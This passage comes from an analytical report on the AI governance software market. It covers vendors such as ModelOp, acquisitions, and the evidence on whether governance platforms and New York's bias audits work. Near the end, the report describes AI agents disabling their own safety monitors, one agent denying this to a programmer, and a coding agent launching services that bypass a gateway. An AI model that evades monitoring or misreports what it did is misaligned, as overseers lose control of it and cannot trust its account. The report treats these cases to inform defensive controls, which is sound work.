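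A delay mostly postpones demand. White & Case advises that the new EU dates give businesses more time without materially reducing the work, so a company that needed a platform for August 2026 will presumably still need one for December 2027. But a sixteen-month delay is much harder for a start-up that pays its staff out of its last funding round than for IBM. Customers have also learned that these dates can move, which gives them a reason to wait. Credo AI and Trustible, which began by turning laws into requirements, are probably more exposed to the delay than ModelOp, whose early customers were American banks.

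Some evidence suggests that demand has held up. Gartner forecast 68% growth for 2027 a month after the postponement, and companies have kept buying start-ups that automate compliance with the AI Act. *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance* (Stan, 2026), a news report on one such purchase, attributes this to heavy duties and little checking. The EU unit that oversees the most advanced models has 36 people, though it can fine their makers up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is larger. However, so little checking could just as easily lead a company to do nothing about compliance.

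Some buyers would pay without any new law. A bank expects its examiner to ask for an inventory, and an insurer that prices policies with models can lose money if one of them is wrong. A company with hundreds of agents may want to know what they cost and what they can reach. Security is another motive. Gartner predicts that by 2029 more than half of successful cyberattacks on AI agents will exploit weak access controls or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Two of Forrester's three causes of growth, the spread of generative AI and pressure to show that AI is trustworthy, would also remain without new laws. These buyers need a legal checklist less, and a gateway or a feature of their existing software may be enough for them.

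### Who is buying whom

Gartner expects large vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms. In August it reasoned that these platforms often build on governance and data systems that companies already have, so the vendors of those systems can add AI features or integrate a specialist's product. It sees more room for start-ups in application security and in software that controls employees' use of AI, and predicts that larger cybersecurity companies will buy many of these start-ups.

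Two acquisitions fit this view closely. In 2025, AuditBoard, a GRC vendor that now calls itself Optro, agreed to buy FairNow, whose software keeps a register of AI systems, assesses their risks and guides customers through compliance. In Help Net Security's *AuditBoard expands AI compliance with FairNow acquisition and Accelerate launch*, AuditBoard's chief executive, Raul Villar Jr., promised to leap ahead of younger competitors, and FairNow's, Guru Sethupathy, called the sale "the logical next step" in reaching more customers.

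In October 2026, the data governance software company Collibra bought trail ML, a three-year-old company in Munich, for an undisclosed price. According to Stan, trail ML's agents work out which rules apply to an AI system, test its controls and block actions that break policy. Collibra claims more than 700 customers, including 78 of the Fortune 500. A specialist would need many years to reach that many large companies through its own sales staff.

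Other deals suggest that buyers come from across the software industry. Anaconda, which distributes tools for data scientists, bought Enkrypt AI in August (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). A week after Collibra's purchase, PE Hub reported that HR Path had bought SnapAI, an AI governance and compliance startup (*Ardian-backed HR Path acquires AI governance and compliance startup SnapAI*, 2026). Analysys Mason's *Agentic AI and governance drove AI and data software providers' acquisitions* lists ServiceNow among the vendors that added governance functions in the second half of 2025.

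In the largest deal, Veeam bought Securiti AI, a broader privacy and data security vendor, for $1.73 billion in October 2025, according to Secure Privacy. That is more than six times what Gartner expects all customers to spend on governance platforms in 2026, so it is a poor guide to what a company that sells only governance software would fetch. Securiti's Cassandra Maldini called the market "hot right now" in IAPP's *Recent privacy tech vendor acquisitions may signal renewed investor interest*, but she was speaking about her own employer's sale.

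No deal since Collibra's appears to involve ModelOp, Credo AI, ValidMind, Holistic AI, Monitaur or Trustible. Secure Privacy has blogged about a possible private-equity deal for OneTrust, but it is a competitor and so a poor source for this.

### What ModelOp could do

ModelOp could stay independent and concentrate on regulated industries, where customers have many old models and like a supplier that favours neither Microsoft nor Amazon. ModelOp has raised little from investors, so those customers run the risk that it runs out of money. They run the software themselves, so they would keep their records if the company failed. But without maintenance, the connections to other vendors' systems would soon break, and the inventory would quickly go out of date once it stopped finding new agents.

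ModelOp could also rely more on partners. Besides Kong and Carahsoft, it works with SolluCIO, which ModelOp says contributes clinical and regulatory expertise, and with Angularis.ai, which combines the software with its own services in an arrangement ModelOp (2025) announced as "governance-as-a-service". With a partner involved, a customer depends on two companies. If a forbidden refund goes through, ModelOp and the gateway's maker may disagree about whether the gateway or the policy it received was at fault. A competitor could also buy one of the partners.

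The remaining option is a sale, most plausibly to a vendor of GRC, data governance or workflow software that wants ModelOp's experience with banks' models. A richer owner could afford more support staff. But Gartner warned in February that consolidation may leave customers with products that no longer meet their specific needs, and a new owner might develop only the features that suit its existing software. If Microsoft bought ModelOp, a bank that ran half its agents on Amazon's systems would have to check whether ModelOp still treated the two companies' systems alike.

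ModelOp is pursuing both independence and partnerships, and how long it can do so depends partly on which estimate of the market's size is right. If dedicated platforms together earn only a few hundred million dollars a year, most specialists will probably have to sell themselves or close. A bank that signs with any of them should therefore secure the right to export its inventory and approval records in a format another product can read.

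## Does this software make AI safer, or does it only produce compliance records?

Three claims about AI governance platforms are easy to confuse. The first is that the software shows an organisation followed its own process, because it records who approved a system and on what evidence. The second is that it finds faults, such as a model that treats similar customers differently, and the third and strongest is that it prevents harm.

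These claims need different evidence. An auditor can read the records to check whether a bank followed its process. Testing whether a tool finds faults requires running it on systems with known faults and counting how many it catches. Showing that it prevents harm requires comparing organisations that use it with similar ones that don't. The public evidence is reasonable on process, patchy on faults and almost nonexistent on harm.

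### Which steps can change what the agent does

Most steps in the invented bank's workflow leave its customer-service agent exactly as it was.

| Step | Can it change what the agent does? |
|---|---|
| Intake form | No. It records what the manager reports |
| Inventory entry | No. It tells staff who owns the agent and what it consists of |
| Risk tier | Only indirectly, by setting how much testing and review the agent gets |
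| Tests | Only if somebody acts on the results |
| Approval | Yes, if the agent can't go live without it |
| Gateway | Yes. It can block or alter a call |
| Monitoring | Only if the owner responds to an alert |
| Retirement | Yes, by cutting off access. The entry that remains is a record |

Microsoft similarly divides AI governance into policy, control, visibility and proof, according to InfoQ. In the bank's workflow, only approval, the gateway and retirement count as control.

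The recording steps still matter, because the bank can't fix a system it doesn't know it has. If the agent starts refunding the wrong customers, staff can use the inventory to find its owner and check whether the loan tool runs on the same model. Approval can keep a badly tested agent away from customers, and the gateway can block a $500 refund before any money moves. It is unclear how often these controls prevent harm in real companies, and whether a careful risk department with a spreadsheet would do much worse.

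Approval is the easiest of these steps to overrate. If reviewers pass every proposal unchanged, approval only produces a record. The share of proposals they reject or send back would help show whether the reviews do more than that, but ModelOp instead advertises how quickly proposals get through. In its June post, ModelOp claims that good programmes put more AI into use "with no rise in incidents nor in headcount" (ModelOp). Holding incidents steady while use grows would be an achievement, but the post gives no figures.

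### Do companies with platforms govern AI better?

The best-known figure in favour of the platforms comes from a Gartner survey of 360 organisations in the second quarter of 2025. Organisations with a platform were 3.4 times as likely as those without one to govern AI with "high effectiveness".

Gartner doesn't explain in its announcement how it measured effectiveness or who judged it. If managers rated their own companies, those who had just paid for a platform had a reason to give high ratings. If the measure counted things like a complete inventory, a platform would raise the score almost by definition. Gartner also leaves out the rates behind the ratio. The 3.4 figure could come from 34% of platform users against 10% of non-users, or from 85% against 25%, but in the first case most platform users still fall short.

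Even with a perfect measure, Gartner's survey would not show whether the platforms help a great deal or merely sell best to careful companies. A bank with a large risk department and an interested board is likely both to govern AI well and to buy software for it. Comparing the same companies before and after they bought a platform would help to separate the two explanations, but Gartner reports no such comparison.

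*Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), a proposal for enforcing AI policy at runtime, cites a finding that 68% of organisations that suffered a breach had no AI governance policy. Without the same figure for organisations that did not suffer a breach, nobody can tell whether having a policy made a difference.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in a public database. It searched the reports for signs of practices that the EU's AI Act, European data protection law and the NIST framework call for. Organisations had detected only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits brought the other 456 to light. The paper coded 87.5% of the 24 as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

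Part of the gap comes from the study's method, so it supports monitoring software less strongly than it appears to. When the researchers coded an incident for monitoring, they counted how it was discovered as evidence, so an incident caught by a company's own monitoring was likely to pass. "Compliance" is also used loosely here, since the study appeared in May 2026, before the AI Act began to apply generally in August.

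Mumtaz and colleagues warn that companies with internal monitoring may also be better run in other ways, and that a public database probably misses many problems that companies find and fix quietly. Those fixes would be the monitoring tools' successes, so the study could understate the tools' effect as easily as overstate it. It did not compare companies with and without governance platforms.

### Tools that recommend poor tests

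A platform can find faults only if its tests are sound, and there is evidence that official guidance has recommended unsound ones. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a World Privacy Forum report, reviewed AI governance tools from around the world, ranging from questionnaires to software. More than 38% of them mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that scholars had found problematic. VentureBeat reports that there were 18 tools, so seven had this problem.

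According to IAPP, the measures are the four-fifths rule, SHAP and LIME. Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment practice, a selection process is suspect if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. A tool that applies the rule to other decisions or other countries uses it outside its intended purpose. SHAP and LIME estimate which inputs most influenced a model's output. Researchers writing in Knowledge at Wharton warn that a model can look neutral in such explanations and still make biased decisions.

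The review focused on tools from governments and international bodies, not commercial platforms such as ModelOp's. Its headline figure also counts tools that only mention a measure together with tools that rely on it. One of its examples, a paper from an Indian government think tank, referred to SHAP and LIME only briefly. The OECD's online catalogue listed at least 12 tools with such measures. The OECD agreed with the criticism but told IAPP that it could not vet every entry.

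The problem could still arise in a commercial product. If a bank's platform comes with a poor fairness test, the bank may run it on several hundred models and file a reassuring report for each. The vendor's best reply is that a central platform also makes the mistake easier to correct. Once the bank's validators find a better test, they can replace the old one everywhere and see which approvals relied on it.

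### What New York's compulsory audits produced

New York City's hiring law requires employers that use certain automated tools to have an independent auditor check them for bias each year and to publish the results. The law does not require the tools to pass, so an employer whose software favours one group can comply by publishing the figures, although it may still break other discrimination laws.

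The main measure is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8, exactly at the four-fifths threshold.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 for audit reports and the notices that employers must give to applicants. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The study confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

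The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law largely lets employers decide whether it covers a tool. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, so the published audits may be more favorable than the unpublished ones.

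Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. They found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier result because the two studies count different things. One audit contains many ratios, so a small share of low ratios can affect a large share of audits. The later sample was also bigger.

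Missing data was a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the auditors left those people out of the calculation. If 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 0.9, well above 0.8. But if another 20 applicants of unknown sex were all women and none advanced, the women's rate would fall to 45 out of 120, or 0.375, and the ratio to 0.75. Using this kind of worst case, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the true ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

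Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law allows test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and in some cases a random-number function generated the applicants' scores. Such an audit can satisfy an audit requirement, but it can't show how the tool treats people.

Companies in the governance market produced part of this record. Holistic AI produced a fifth of the reports, tying for the most of any auditor. Eticas.ai, another auditing company, built software to automate the law's tests. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, by its staff members Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), describes problems with the data, the groups covered and the metrics. Automating such tests makes them cheaper to run but does not improve them.

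The city's checks on these documents were weak too. In a December 2025 audit, the State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible agency had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also placed test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. The agency has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

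Defenders of governance software can fairly argue that New York's results reflect the law more than the tools. The city required companies to publish audits without setting a standard, and then hardly checked compliance. Better records would have helped. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of a tool's first use in 86% of the audits, and they recommend version numbers, a standard format and a permanent archive of old results. A governance platform can provide all of these inside a company, but it can't make anybody act on a bad result.

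Governance software also can't guarantee a complete AI inventory. City & State (2026) reported on a separate state audit of New York City's own AI, which noted that the city relies on agencies to report the tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. A longer list may reflect more AI or more honest reporting, but it doesn't show how many tools are missing. Discovery software from ModelOp and Holistic AI can fill some of the gaps, but it finds only AI that leaves traces in systems it can search.

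### Has anyone tested whether the tools work?

Researchers have mostly tested whether people can use responsible-AI tools, and have seldom tested whether the tools have any effect. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications about 27 tools, including software kits, documentation templates and workshop guides. Most of the evaluations were small usability studies in which researchers interviewed people or watched them try the tool. Four publications used case studies to support claims about effectiveness.

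Berman and colleagues consider a tool effective if using it in a particular setting causes the intended result. A template can be easy to fill in and still have no effect on what the company releases. The 27 tools were varied but not a representative sample, and the researchers excluded two others because they were available only under commercial licences. Their findings are therefore a reason for caution about the field, but they don't establish whether ModelOp's software is effective.

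More recent work has not filled the gap. *PASTA* (2026), a paper about software that checks AI systems against several policies at once, compared ten commercial governance platforms. The platforms had similar functions, including a register of AI systems, but vendors typically kept how the products worked confidential. Outsiders can compare feature lists more easily than they can test the products. *Governing at Machine Speed* proposes a five-layer system for runtime enforcement but leaves its deployment and testing to future research.

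A bank could test this fairly. If it planned to introduce a platform over two years, it could randomly choose which divisions got it first, then compare how many faulty systems each division released and how quickly it fixed them. The early divisions would probably report more faults at first because they would be looking harder, so the bank would need outside testers to examine the systems in every division. Berman and colleagues point to education, where researchers run trials of new teaching methods even though pupils change schools and policies change midway. They acknowledge that continually updated software is harder to test than a fixed method. Vendors could object that serious AI failures are too rare for one bank's trial to measure, which is a good reason to also count faults and wrongly permitted actions.

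### Where sellers and critics agree

ModelOp agrees with critics of paperwork, writing in a June post that "governance that lives in documents isn't enforcement." Dion Hinchcliffe, research chief at Frontier, reached the same view in his November 2026 review of the market, writing that "a registry without enforcement is an incomplete control system." He observed that even a perfectly logged agent can spend its budget before anyone reads the log.

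*Traccia* (2026), a paper that proposes its own governance platform, also criticises monitoring products because they can record an agent's misbehaviour but can't interrupt it. Its agreement with ModelOp is not fully independent, since both offer enforcement software and would benefit if customers decided that their existing records were inadequate. Hinchcliffe's review has less of this conflict of interest, but he relied on public documents and did not test the products.

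Hinchcliffe also criticised enforcement without business context. At the invented bank, a gateway might check the agent's $40 refund request against the $50 limit without any record that the customer received the same refund yesterday, or that the bank had promised its regulator to stop refunding that type of fee. The people who know these things work in other departments, and their rules reach the gateway through the inventory and approval process. This is the best argument for ModelOp's approach, which keeps the policies in one place and lets a partner block the calls.

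### When an agent can reach its own monitor

Runtime enforcement works only if the agent can't switch it off. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding work. One of them then denied it to a human programmer, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. It did not class the two incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

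OpenAI could not say whether the agents had followed their instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. Either way, a company that wants to control its agents faces the same practical problem. These agents had enough access to change the systems that were supposed to monitor them.

The incidents involved OpenAI's internal monitoring, so they didn't test ModelOp or its partners, but they do show that customers should ask whether an agent could alter or bypass its controls. If the bank's refund agent can use only its two tools, it can't alter the gateway. A coding agent is riskier. If it can edit the files that determine how the bank's software starts, it might launch a service that never connects to the gateway, so the gateway couldn't block the service's actions. The bank should keep the controls under accounts that no agent can use and treat a sudden absence of monitoring data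 as an alarm. It also shouldn't rely on an agent's own statement that monitoring is on.

Runtime controls may still be worth keeping despite this case. After earlier incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safety system in several layers, including monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions. A gateway that judges each call separately may miss a series of harmless-looking steps that add up to something nobody approved. OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests and reported that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use.

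OpenAI could also change the model's training, which the bank can't do. Governance platforms control how a company uses AI, but they don't align the underlying model, meaning they don't make it more honest or more inclined to follow its instructions. If the bank's agent tends to mislead customers about fees, the bank can rewrite the agent's instructions, limit what it can do, choose another model or shut the agent down. Unless the bank trains the model itself, only the provider can make a lasting change to that tendency.

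*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that an AI provider's safety rules suit catastrophic risks better than a company's everyday decisions, for which the company needs its own approvals and evidence. The paper acknowledges that its authors may be biased towards this kind of system because they are close to it. But the argument is plainly right about the bank's refunds, because an AI company that serves thousands of businesses has no way of knowing that this bank's limit is $50.
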